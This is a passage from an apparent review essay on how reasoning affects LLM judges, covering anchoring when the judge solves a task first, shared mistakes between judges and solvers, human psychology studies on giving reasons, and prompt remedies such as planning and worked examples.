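Researchers often use "overthinking" for any reasoning that is longer than necessary. Li and colleagues use it this way when they suggest that overthinking is why DeepSeek-V4 did slightly worse on multiple-choice questions with thinking on. *BiasTrace* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly as excessive doubt or complexity in a trace, such as repeatedly second-guessing its own reasoning or returning to the same answer options more than three times. Under this definition, a trace that keeps switching between B and C counts as overthinking even if it is shorter than an orderly calculation that doesn't count.

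Ramineni and colleagues applied this definition to BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. Many of its questions don't give enough information to choose between two people, so the right answer is "unknown". The researchers counted an answer as biased only if it was wrong and matched the stereotype the question targeted. Only 0.72% of about 125,000 reasoning traces from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B ended in a biased answer.

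The researchers checked DeepSeek-V3.2's labels against those of human annotators, then used the model to label the traces for overthinking and several other behaviours. Of these behaviours, overthinking was the strongest predictor of a biased answer, particularly when the right answer was "unknown". With trace length held constant, overthinking was associated with 2.47 times the odds of a biased answer. The part of overthinking that was unrelated to length gave almost the same figure, 2.41, so the association comes mainly from the wavering itself rather than from trace length. Because biased answers were rare, an increase of this size would raise a typical risk from about 7 to 18 in 1,000.

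Wavering may still be a symptom instead of a cause. The analysis controlled for the model, the prompt, the type of question and the social category, but some individual questions may be confusing enough to cause both wavering and errors. Also, when "unknown" is the right answer, a model that considers it early on and ends up choosing a stereotype must have switched answers.

The same study found that more reasoning doesn't always come with more bias. When Ramineni and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from low to medium, a smaller share of its wrong answers to the ambiguous questions matched the stereotype.

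## Whether solving the task first helps the judge or anchors it

The effect of a reasoning trace may depend less on its length than on what the judge does in it. In solve-then-judge, the judge works out its own answer in the trace before assessing the candidates' answers. For example, it solves a mathematics problem, compares its result with each candidate's final answer, looks for the step where the solutions diverge, and then gives its verdict.

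The case for solving the task first is that it gives the judge a basis other than style for comparing the answers. A judge that has calculated an answer of 42 has a reason to prefer the candidate that also got 42, even if the other is longer, comes first or cites a professor.

A single prompt can include the question and the candidate answers, with an instruction to solve the question before grading. Alternatively, the judge can solve the question in a separate call, without seeing the candidates, and then grade them in a second call using its solution as a reference answer. The separate call costs more, but it prevents the candidates from influencing the solution.

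### Ten mathematics questions

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 judged mathematics answers more accurately after solving the problems itself. It compared answers from two early open models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, to ten questions, judging each pair in both orders for a total of 20 verdicts. A verdict counted as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times with the ordinary prompt, 6 times when asked to solve the problem first, and 3 times when given its own separately written answer as a reference.

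With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 misgraded at least one problem that it could solve when the researchers asked it separately. The candidates' answers had misled it, so lack of ability doesn't fully explain the failures. Having GPT-4 solve the problem before grading, in the same prompt, didn't always prevent this. In many cases, its own solution contained exactly the same mistake as the answers it had just read.

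The fall from 14 failures to 6 is probably real, but the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance. The test counted only wrong answers that GPT-4 accepted, so it couldn't show whether solving the task first made GPT-4 reject more correct answers.

That omission matters because a judge's own answers can be wrong. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked the reference answers GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and found 15 of them incorrect or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but GPT-4 made a sign error, got 0 and concluded that the points lie on a line. A judge that relied on this reference would mark the correct answer wrong.

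### RM-R1's rule

RM-R1, a judge trained with reinforcement learning, solves the task first only in some cases. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that tells the judge to label each task "Reasoning" or "Chat". Reasoning covers mathematics, programming and questions that need specialist knowledge or several steps of inference. The judge solves these itself, then compares both answers with its solution. Chat covers open-ended conversation, rewriting and safety. For these tasks, the judge writes a list of weighted criteria, explains its choices and grades the answers against the list. Both answers are in the prompt from the start, so RM-R1 can still copy their mistakes, as GPT-4 did.

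The researchers added the parts of their method one at a time to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Version | Reasoning | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.3% | 95.8% | 74.3% | 86.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 94.4% | 92.5% | 81.5% | 89.7% |
| With the rubric prompt | 94.2% | 93.0% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| With task labels as well | 96.3% | 92.3% | 82.6% | 91.6% |
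| Full RM-R1, which first imitates reasoning traces | 95.2% | 95.3% | 83.1% | 91.9% |

Reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy on Reasoning by 8.1 points, and adding the task labels raised it by another 2.1. The labels determine when the judge solves first, so those 2.1 points are the closest available estimate of the rule's effect. But no row in the table isolates the effect of solving first, and a judge trained on mathematics might solve problems in its trace without being told to. The table also reports accuracy rather than bias.

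### What happens when the judge's own answer is wrong

The main objection is that the judge may anchor on its own solution and assess the correctness of other answers by whether they match it.

For example, suppose a judge solves 80% of problems and accepts only answers that match its own. It rejects every correct answer to the problems it got wrong, which makes 20% of all correct answers. It accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. If that happens half the time when the judge errs, it accepts 10% of wrong answers. With *s* for the share of problems the judge solves and *m* for the chance that a wrong candidate matches the judge's wrong answer:

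correct answers rejected = 1 − *s*

wrong answers accepted = (1 − *s*) × *m*

The judge makes all of these errors on problems it can't solve. It rejects every correct answer to those problems and accepts half of the wrong ones, which is worse than chance.

Bias tests could miss this. If the same judge compares a right answer with a wrong one, it picks the right one in 80% of pairs and the wrong one in 10%. Order, length or a fake poll can affect the verdict only in the other 10%, where neither answer matches its own. The judge would therefore look very consistent despite its mistakes.

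In the example, the judge's failures are unrelated to the candidate's, but models often fail on the same problems. The table shows the effect of this overlap when the judge and the candidate each solve 80 of 100 problems.

| Problems both solve | Same wrong answer when both fail | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 97% |
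| 64 | 90% | 20% | 18% | 95% |
| 76 | 50% | 5% | 40% | 90% |
| 76 | 90% | 5% | 72% | 84% |

When both fail on mostly the same problems, the judge rejects fewer correct answers but accepts far more wrong ones. In the last row, 84% of the answers it accepts are correct, little better than the 80% it would get by accepting everything.

### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

Real judges don't rely only on matching, so the example may exaggerate the problem. Krumdick and colleagues measured how much a judge's grading depends on whether it can answer the question. They used MT-Bench's 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and 160 new ones on business and finance. Six models answered every question, and people marked the answers correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges, with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference answer written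 by a person. The judges could reason before giving a verdict in all three conditions.

The table gives Cohen's kappa for pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. A kappa of 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The arrows show how kappa changes from judging with no reference to judging with the judge's own answer as the reference.

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly | Questions it answered incorrectly | Answered incorrectly, human reference |
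|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 → 0.78 | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 → 0.74 | 0.27 → 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 | 0.60 → 0.83 | 0.22 → 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 → 0.45 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 → 0.45 | 0.16 → 0.09 | 0.52 |

Every judge graded better after seeing its own answer when that answer was right, and worse when it was wrong. Most of the gains were large, but each loss was within the margin of error. Even without a reference, the judges graded badly on questions they had got wrong, so most of the damage seems to come from not knowing the answer, with anchoring adding a little more. Across all questions, using their own answers improved all five judges, and GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.47 to 0.64.

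When the judges graded one answer at a time, using their own answer as a reference raised agreement for four of the five judges, even on questions they had answered incorrectly. This may be because most answers to a hard question are wrong, so a judge that rejects every answer that differs from its own wrong one is often right by accident. The pairs were different because one answer was always correct.

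In a second, more direct test of anchoring, the researchers edited the human references to make them wrong but kept their style. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement fell from 0.46 with no reference to 0.21 with a wrong one, because judges rejected many correct answers. A reference copied from an unrelated question did not lower agreement, which was 0.50. So a plausible wrong answer can mislead a judge more than no answer, though judges sometimes noticed that the reference was wrong and overruled it.

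Krumdick and colleagues also report that a judge favors itself more when its own answers serve as references than when it has no reference. They compared how often judges accepted their own wrong answers and those of other models. This comparison may overstate the preference because, as Roytburg and colleagues noted, a judge's own wrong answers are all to questions it has failed at least once. Still, a judge that repeats its own mistake in the reference will naturally accept that mistake in a candidate answer.

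### Shared mistakes

If matching mistakes are the problem, judges should be worst at grading themselves and models like them. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with models that reasoned about a solution and then declared it correct or incorrect. They measured the benefit as

verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

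In the worked example, this gain falls from 17 points in the first row to 4 in the last. Lu and colleagues found the same tendency in 21 chat and reasoning models. The gain was smallest when a model judged its own solutions, larger when it judged those of other models in its family, and largest when it judged those of models from other families. It also shrank as the judge's answers became more similar to the solver's. Better problem solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

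Difficulty affects the two kinds of error differently. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and 14 open models judge one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and logic questions. Judges accepted fewer of the correct answers as problems got harder. After examining the reasoning traces behind these rejections, the researchers attribute much of the pattern to mistakes the judges made while solving the problems themselves. This is what we would expect from the worked example.

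Zhou, Xu and colleagues found no clear trend in how often judges accept wrong answers as problems get harder, although based on the example, we would also expect them to accept more. Perhaps hard problems have more possible wrong answers, so the judge and the candidate are less likely to make the same mistake. Which model wrote the answer mattered more, since judges were worse at catching errors by stronger models.

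Judges reject some correct answers for reasons other than failing to solve the problem. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used judges that estimated the probability that a short factual answer was correct, without solving the question first. One judge, set to accept only answers it rated above 0.98, rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer 0.96. Judges from four different companies also rejected many of the same correct answers. Some overlap is inevitable when judges are this strict, but the result suggests that choosing a judge and a candidate from different model families won't always prevent them from making the same mistakes.

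### Right answers that do not match

A judge can solve a problem correctly and still reject a correct answer that looks different from its own. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a program that rejected 0.028672 because the reference answer was written as 448/15625, which is the same number. Across 500 mathematics problems, the program rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The LLM judge in this test rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, although an LLM should be better at recognising equivalent forms.

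It is harder to tell whether two answers are equivalent when they are written in prose. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, but accepted only 3% of those that people rejected. Some of the answers the judge rejected were consistent with the facts but less specific than it required. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a similar problem with questions that have several right answers. Judges that rely only on reference answers give low scores to correct answers missing from the references, and averaging several judges doesn't help if they all make this error. When a judge solves the task first, its solution is a reference of this kind, and usually contains only one answer.

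Matching can also inflate scores. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), judges gave too much credit to student work that reached the right result through faulty reasoning. In two of the examples, the judge identified the main error and still scored the work too highly. A judge that knows the right answer still has to decide how many points to deduct for a missing step.

### Checking an answer without solving the problem

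A judge can sometimes check an answer that it couldn't have found. One of MT-Bench's questions asks for a value of *x* that makes 4*x*³ − 9*x* − 14 equal zero. Solving a cubic equation takes some work, but to check *x* = 2 the judge only has to calculate 32 − 18 − 14.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some evidence that checking is easier than solving, even in advanced mathematics. Three models wrote solutions to open-ended problems and then judged each step of their own work. They consistently judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that approved every step would have the same score on both measures, so these models must have caught some of their own errors. But this comparison of individual steps doesn't show that they could judge whether a whole solution was right.

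This suggests having the judge try to refute the candidate's answer before solving the problem. *ODSA* (2026) prompts the judge to assume the answer is wrong, substitute it into the problem's conditions, look for counterexamples and test extreme cases. The judge solves the problem to confirm the answer only if it survives these checks. This order delays the anchor, but the judge's whole trace up to that point is about the candidate's answer, which could make it more likely to copy a mistake. A fair test would compare both orders with the same judge and count both wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted answers.

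### When there is no single right answer

For a request such as a travel blog about Hawaii, a good answer needn't resemble the one the judge writes. If the judge treats its version as the standard, it will probably favour answers with a similar structure and tone. Its draft is more useful when the request has definite requirements. Krumdick and colleagues cite earlier work by Zeng and colleagues, who found that references written by the judge generally helped it assess whether an answer had followed instructions.

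For open-ended tasks, the closest equivalent to solving first is writing the criteria first, as RM-R1 does. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes this as making implicit standards explicit. Criteria leave room for different good answers, but the judge can anchor on them too. If it reads the candidates before writing the criteria, it may choose criteria that favor the answer it already prefers. In RM-R1's ablation, the rubric prompt improved accuracy by only 0.5 points on Chat and about 1 point on both Chat Hard and Safety.

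A judge can also write good criteria but lack the facts to apply them. In one of RM-R1's examples, a user asks about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge labels this as Chat, so it writes criteria without first listing the symptoms. It sensibly gives accuracy the most weight, at 40%, then marks one answer down partly for including vision loss, on the grounds that it isn't typical of the disease. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss, so that criticism is at least doubtful.

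## Whether giving reasons improves human judgement

Psychologists have tested whether people judge better when they have to give reasons. In some experiments, people who explained their preferences made worse choices, while in others, giving reasons made people less biased or less overconfident. Most of the experiments that found worse choices were small, and one closely related finding has failed to replicate.

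### Jams and posters

The best-known experiment, reported in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), compared 49 students' ratings of five strawberry jams with experts' ratings. About half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their major. The correlation between the students' rankings and the experts' was 0.55 for those who wrote about their major and 0.11 for those who analysed the jams, according to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*.

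In a second experiment, 243 students chose university courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every attribute of every course. A control group's choices agreed more than either group's with the evaluations of students who had taken the courses. Wilson and Schooler argue that analysing reasons made students focus on the wrong criteria, while rating every attribute made the courses seem more alike.

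Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, explain how giving reasons could do this. People often can't say exactly why they like something. When asked for reasons, they mention features that are easy to put into words, then adopt the opinion those features suggest. Someone who loves a Monet might find it easiest to say that a haystack is a dull subject, and so come to like the painting less.

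The MIT Press Reader raises doubts about the jam experiment. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining their preferences, so they had to rely on memory. In an early version, five students explained each preference straight after tasting, and their ratings agreed better with the experts', though five people are too few to be conclusive. The students may also have adjusted their ratings to match the reasons they had just written.

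Experts are also a flawed standard, since a person who disagrees with them about jam isn't making a mistake. Wilson and colleagues therefore tested whether people were happy with their own choices. They had 43 women rate five posters (a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones) and then choose one to take home. Of the 21 who hadn't analysed their reasons, 20 took the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 14 of the 22 who had.

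Several weeks later, the researchers phoned the women and reached 40 of them. They asked whether each woman still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much she liked it, and how much money she would want for it. On a scale that combined these answers and had an average of about zero, the women who had analysed their reasons scored −0.26 and the others scored 0.26.

Wilson and colleagues think that the reasons changed people's opinions for a while and that their original tastes then returned. The written reasons did predict the women's ratings closely, with an average correlation of 0.93. But women who analysed their reasons and still took an art poster were less happy with it than women in the control group who took one, averaging −0.10 compared with 0.23. The groups are small, so this difference may be chance, but it suggests that choosing a different kind of poster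 may not explain all of the regret.

Analysing reasons lowered average satisfaction from 0.21 to −0.54 among women who had taken few art courses, but only from 0.14 to −0.02 among those with more training. The difference between these two falls wasn't statistically significant, though it agrees with earlier work by the same researchers on political attitudes. Knowledgeable people seem to give reasons that match their overall opinion, so stating those reasons changes the opinion less.

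### Deliberation and consistency

A poor judgement can still be consistent. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, tested whether thinking about a preference also makes it less consistent. Students rated the same items twice, 40 to 50 minutes apart, on an unmarked scale that the researchers scored from −25 to 25. One group had to think hard and find clear reasons before each rating, while another had to go with its first impression. The figures are the average distance between the two ratings, so higher numbers mean less consistency.

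| Items rated | Students | With deliberation | First impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 32 | 7.85 | 5.83 |
| Paintings | 73 | 3.82 | 3.09 |
| Jelly beans | 60 | 4.72 | 3.19 |
| Apartments with nine attributes | 90 | 6.60 | 5.18 |
| Apartments with three attributes | The same 90 | 4.54 | 4.91 |

In the jelly bean experiment, a group given no instructions about how to decide scored 3.44, close to the first-impression group. This suggests that deliberation lowered consistency rather than first impressions raising it. Half of the paintings came from the Museum of Modern Art in New York and half from the Museum of Bad Art in Boston, and deliberation didn't help students tell the two sets apart.

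Nordgren and Dijksterhuis argue that people weight an item's features differently each time they deliberate, and that this matters more when there are many features. In their fifth experiment, with 93 students, those who judged Chinese characters only by their symmetry had an inconsistency score of 5.61, compared with 7.25 for those who considered five features. This is somewhat relevant to judging methods that fix the criteria in advance, but a single criterion can make ratings consistent without making them good.

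The evidence for this effect is weaker than five successful experiments might suggest. The main results had p-values between 0.028 and 0.06. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if deliberation had no effect.) If the effect were large enough for samples of this size to detect reliably, some p-values should have been much smaller. Values clustered around 0.05 often appear when researchers try several analyses or publish only their successes, though they don't prove that this happened here. The manipulation was also mild. In the first session, students who deliberated spent 4.6 seconds on each character, compared with 2.4 seconds for the others.

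In related work, Dijksterhuis and his colleagues reported that people chose better among complicated options after being distracted than after deliberating, but later studies have cast doubt on this. In one early study, 60% picked the best car after solving anagrams, compared with 25% after thinking about the choice. The MIT Press Reader describes a later experiment with almost 400 participants in which about 60% chose the best option whether or not they deliberated. *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious* also reports failed replications. These failures concern the benefits of distraction, so they don't directly refute the results on consistency, but they are a reason to be cautious about those results.

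The jam study has few recorded replications. FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?* gives access to a registry with more than 4,400 original findings and attempts to replicate them. The registry's page for the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which published the jam study, doesn't list it. But the registry is incomplete, so there may be replications it doesn't include.

### Reasons against one's own view

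The best-known evidence that reasons can help concerns confidence. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people are overconfident because they look for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen and disregard evidence against it. Overconfidence can be measured as

overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of answers that are right

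Someone who claims to be 80% sure of each answer but gets 65% right is overconfident by 15 points. In the first experiment, people answered two-choice questions. Their confidence matched their accuracy much better when they listed reasons for and against both answers before choosing.

In the second experiment, people chose an answer, then wrote a reason for it, a reason against it or one of each before stating their confidence. Only writing a reason against the answer helped. In Koriat and colleagues' theory, people already think of supporting reasons without being asked, which explains why writing one made no difference.

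People in the second experiment had already chosen their answers, so the improvement was only in their confidence. A similar improvement in an LLM judge wouldn't show up in tests that record only which answer it picks, but it would matter to a developer who used the judge's confidence to decide which comparisons to send to a human.

*Known Unknowns* (2015) cites this technique as a successful way to reduce overconfidence, and other psychologists have adapted it to hindsight bias, people's tendency to think they would have predicted an outcome they already know. But in *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers who listed reasons why they might not achieve their stated goals in their cases had no better calibrated confidence than other lawyers.

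*Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) applied a similar idea to bias. People with strong views on capital punishment read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Without special instructions, they tended to rate the study that supported their view as better designed, and their views became more extreme. Telling them to be fair and objective barely helped. Bias fell much more when people had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

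In a second experiment, people chose questions to find out about someone's personality. Considering the opposite again reduced bias more than an instruction to be fair did. People who are told to be fair may think they already are, whereas considering the opposite gives them something specific to check. FORRT doesn't list a replication of this study, although the two experiments support each other on quite different tasks.

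### Reasons that correct and reasons that defend

Giving reasons can correct a person's judgement only if they are still willing to change it. If they have already decided and look only for support, they use the reasons to defend their judgement. For example, a judge who hastily preferred one answer might notice, without expecting to, that the other is more complete, and change their mind. A judge who prefers long answers might also write "This answer is more complete", but only because they went looking for something to praise in the longer one.

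*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews experiments in which people expected to justify their judgements to someone. Accountability sometimes reduced bias, sometimes had no effect and sometimes made bias worse, and the review examines when each happens.

Having to explain a judgement improves it most when people know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it, and when they don't know what their audience thinks. They then tend to anticipate objections and notice weaknesses in their own reasoning. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy and cares about how they reached the judgement. If people know the audience's opinion in advance, they often adopt it because that takes less effort. If they learn about the audience only after making up their minds, they mostly defend their decision.

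More careful thought can also increase bias when the biased choice is easier to justify. For example, people tend to make less extreme predictions about someone when the useful information comes with irrelevant details. Expecting to have to justify the prediction can strengthen this effect, apparently because conscientious people try to use everything they know. An LLM judge might similarly look for relevance in a sentence about one assistant's hobbies.

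Wilson and colleagues' poster study doesn't fit neatly into this distinction. The women wrote their reasons before choosing, and many of those reasons seem to have contradicted their first impressions rather than defended them. Their choices changed, but for the worse by their own later standards. So being willing to change a judgement isn't enough, because the reasons also have to capture what matters.

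### Analytic and intuitive tasks

*When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?* (McMackin and Slovic, 2000) tested whether the effect of giving reasons depends on the task. In the intuitive task, people judged how well liked a set of advertisements was. In the analytic task, they estimated uncertain quantities, such as the length of the Amazon. Giving reasons made judgements worse on the intuitive task and better on the analytic one.

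This supports Wilson and Schooler's finding with different researchers and materials, although it isn't an exact repeat of the jam study. It also helps explain why the literature looks contradictory. A person estimating the Amazon's length can reason from the width of South America and discover that their first guess was far too low. An advertisement's appeal can't be worked out in a similar way, and the features that are easiest to describe may have little to do with that appeal.

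The results depend on how researchers define good judgement. Giving reasons could improve one measure, such as agreement with experts, later satisfaction, consistency or calibration, while making another worse. The difference between analytic and intuitive tasks doesn't explain all of these studies' results. For example, whether capital punishment deters murder is a factual question, but people defended their opinions about it until they had to consider the opposite.

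### What carries over to LLM judges

The contrast between analytic and intuitive tasks resembles the one between factual and preference tasks in tests of LLM judges. Jayarao and colleagues found that thinking made Qwen3-4B much more consistent on programming and mathematics, but did not change its position consistency on ordinary chat. From the human studies, we would expect the gain on checkable questions and also some harm on matters of taste, though the evidence for that harm in models is patchier.

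One possible case is the judge that Jia and colleagues trained to reason about creative writing. It picked the better text less often than a conventional reward model that gave no reasoning. This resembles the result of the poster study, but the reward model had also learned from more data, which may explain the difference. Another possible case is the judge whose reasoning led it to reject the better medical answer because of a tuning fork. That fault was easy to state and seems to have outweighed the answer's overall quality.

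The analogy has limits, partly because people and models produce their reasons differently. A person can form an impression of a jam without words, then write reasons that have little to do with that impression. When an LLM judge writes its reasoning before its verdict, the reasoning is part of the computation that produces the verdict, but an explanation written afterwards can't change it.

An LLM judge can still use its trace to defend a judgement, such as the kind of preliminary guess that Dang and colleagues describe. The trace may also omit factors that affected the verdict, as Betley and colleagues' experiments with bets showed.

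Some of the harm in the human experiments may come from limits that matter less for LLM judges. Students had to remember how five jams tasted, whereas an LLM judge has both answers in its prompt while it reasons. The effect of reasoning is also easier to measure in a model, because the same model can judge the same pair of answers with and without reasoning. Wilson and colleagues had to compare different people, because a person's first choice of poster could influence a second.

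A bigger difference between these students and an LLM judge is that the students got no feedback on whether their reasons had led to a good choice, while a judge trained with reinforcement learning does. The judge could therefore learn which criteria predict human preferences, even when people can't explain those preferences well. It could also learn to write persuasive defences of a shortcut, because the usual reward depends only on the verdict. Lerner and Tetlock found that people think more carefully when they must account for their process, which suggests rewarding the reasoning as well. But they studied people who expected an audience, and changing a model's weights is a very different process.

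The table separates the lessons that researchers have tested on models in some form from those that rest on human evidence.

| Finding in people | Status for LLM judges |
|---|---|
| Reasons help on analytic tasks | Tested: thinking helped Qwen3 judges most on programming and mathematics |
| Reasons can harm judgements of taste | Partly tested: a chain of thought increased the effect of position on four small models' investment choices, but thinking didn't lower Qwen3's position consistency on chat |
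| Asking for fairness does little | Partly tested: early judges showed strong position bias despite an instruction to ignore order |
| Considering the opposite reduces bias | Hypothesis: a judge might ask whether it would still prefer an answer if the other one had come first |
| A reason against the chosen answer reduces overconfidence | Hypothesis: this concerns the judge's stated confidence more than its choice |
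| People adopt an audience's known opinion | Partly tested: fake polls sway judges, but R1 and R1-70b usually resisted them better than their non-reasoning counterparts |
| Rewarding careful reasoning works better than rewarding results | Hypothesis: the human evidence concerns accountability, not training |

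## Which forms of reasoning reduce bias

Some researchers argue that the form of a judge's reasoning matters more than whether it reasons at all. A judge that reasons freely can start from a cue, such as an answer's length, and then look for reasons to support it. This is harder to do if the judge has to follow a plan, watch for a particular bias or respond to a reviewer's criticism. Some remedies based on this idea add only one instruction, while others add a second model. Developers can also have the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders.

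### Planning before weighing the answers

Huang and colleagues propose a method called PlanJudge to address the bias they found in reasoning judges. It first produces a plan for evaluating answers to the question that separates primary criteria from secondary ones. The judge then reads the two answers, follows the plan step by step and gives its verdict.

Huang and colleagues tried plans they wrote by hand for each type of task, plans the judge wrote itself, and a combination of the two. The judge gets the question but not the answers when it writes a plan, so it can't choose criteria to suit an answer it already prefers. The table gives accuracy on BiasBench.

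| Judge | No plan | Hand-written plan | Judge's own plan | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | 81.3% | 92.1% | 81.3% | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 65.0% | 75.0% | 81.3% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (ordinary) | 82.5% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 93.6% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 67.5% | 82.5% | 83.8% | 95.0% |

The combined plan raised R1's accuracy by 32.5 points, twice the gap between R1 and V3 without a plan. With the combined plan, each reasoning judge's accuracy was within two points of its ordinary counterpart's. On this test, a good plan improved accuracy much more than built-in reasoning did.

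Both reasoning judges also gained about 16 points from their own plans, while V3 gained nothing and Qwen2.5 lost 7.5 points. Reasoning models may write better plans, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two pairs of models and about 80 test items.

PlanJudge's combined plan raised the four judges' general accuracy, measured on RewardBench, by 0.4 to 3.4 points. The planning prompt lets the judge include a worked reference answer, so some of the benefit may come from solving the task before seeing the candidates.

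The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because the prompt for the second step also includes an instruction to ignore the answers' order and length. The hand-written plans are also tailored to the benchmark. The plan for RewardBench's Chat questions describes the worse answer as "typically brief", which helps on that benchmark but would create length bias elsewhere.

### Structured reasoning in mathematics grading

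*Rethinking LLM Judges*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, compares free and structured reasoning more directly. LLM judges and people graded the same solutions to competition mathematics problems. Free reasoning often made the judges less consistent and didn't significantly change their agreement with human grades. Structured reasoning often improved agreement compared with scoring without reasoning, especially in reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

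Methods with several steps, including a debate between models, consistently did worse than simpler ones. The most reliable method was a single prompt that told the judge to compare the student's solution with a reference answer. It ranked among the top three methods for all five models and first for three of them. But a reference answer gives the judge knowledge as well as structure, and these results measure agreement and consistency rather than resistance to particular cues.

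The best structure may also depend on the problem. *Mixture of Graders* tested 13 grading strategies, and comparison with a reference again did best on average. In hindsight, a different strategy would have been best on 76% of problems. That figure exaggerates the possible improvement, because with 13 strategies to choose from, one will often beat the default by luck. Better evidence comes from a program that chose a strategy using only the problem and its reference answer. It reduced the mean squared error by up to 27.8% compared with the best single strategy. (Zhang and colleagues' router similarly chose when to reason at all.)

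Criteria written in advance can also mislead a judge. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics evaluation platform MathArena, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write grading rubrics from reference solutions. Small problems with the rubrics' wording often misled the judges and caused much of their disagreement with human graders.

RAND, an American research organisation, found that grading with a single rubric was more accurate than using more complex methods, and that splitting up the criteria was consistently less accurate. Kim and colleagues, however, found that judges located more mathematical errors when they checked each step in a separate call. The steps of a proof may be easier to assess separately than criteria such as clarity and completeness, which overlap.

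### Warnings, self-reflection and worked examples

Wang and colleagues tested three remedies that change only the prompt. A targeted prompt warned the judge about all four biases they studied, for example by telling it to form its own opinion before considering what others think. A general self-reflection prompt told the judge to check its reasoning for bias and correct any it found, without naming specific biases. The third remedy gave the judge five worked examples in which the right answer went against a cue.

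The table shows the five models' average accuracy on the Truthy preference data and the chemistry questions when a fake poll favoured a wrong answer. Changes are in points.

| Remedy | Truthy | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 50% |
| Targeted prompt | 66% (+19) | 48% (−2) |
| General self-reflection | 57% (+10) | 58% (+8) |
| Worked examples | 74% (+27) | 54% (+4) |

The judges averaged 64% on Truthy without the poll. The targeted prompt roughly restored that accuracy, while the worked examples raised it another 10 points. Learning to ignore the poll wouldn't explain the extra gain. The majority is wrong in Wang and colleagues' printed bandwagon example, so the judges may have learned to vote against the majority. Zhou and colleagues' trained judge may have learned a similar shortcut.

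The chemistry gains are even harder to interpret as reductions in bias, because the poll hadn't lowered average accuracy in chemistry. The 4-point gain from worked examples also came entirely from Llama 3.3 70B, which rose from 43% to 81%, while the other four judges lost 5 points on average. Llama had scored only 35% without any poll, so resisting the poll can't explain its gain.

In the bandwagon and authority tests, self-reflection helped reasoning models only slightly more than ordinary ones. Across both datasets, it raised accuracy by an average of about 9 points for reasoning models and 8 for ordinary ones, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it works particularly well for reasoning models.

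The remedies barely helped with position bias. The table gives average accuracy with the right answer first and then last.

| Remedy | Truthy | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% and 74% | 50% and 42% |
| Targeted prompt | 68% and 74% | 52% and 43% |
| General self-reflection | 69% and 78% | 52% and 42% |
| Worked examples | 65% and 69% | 45% and 41% |

Worked examples narrowed the accuracy gap between answer positions on chemistry, but only because accuracy fell more when the right answer came first. (Wang and colleagues report a 6-point gain on Truthy for answers in first place in their text, but their table shows a 5-point loss.) Their worked example for position bias may have been a poor match for the test. In the example, the judge learns to disregard a remark in the prompt that the first option is probably correct, but the test contains no such remark.

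This may be a more general problem with warnings about position. A judge can identify and disregard a poll in its prompt, but one prompt doesn't show whether the judge would choose differently if the answers were swapped.

### A separate model that reviews the verdict

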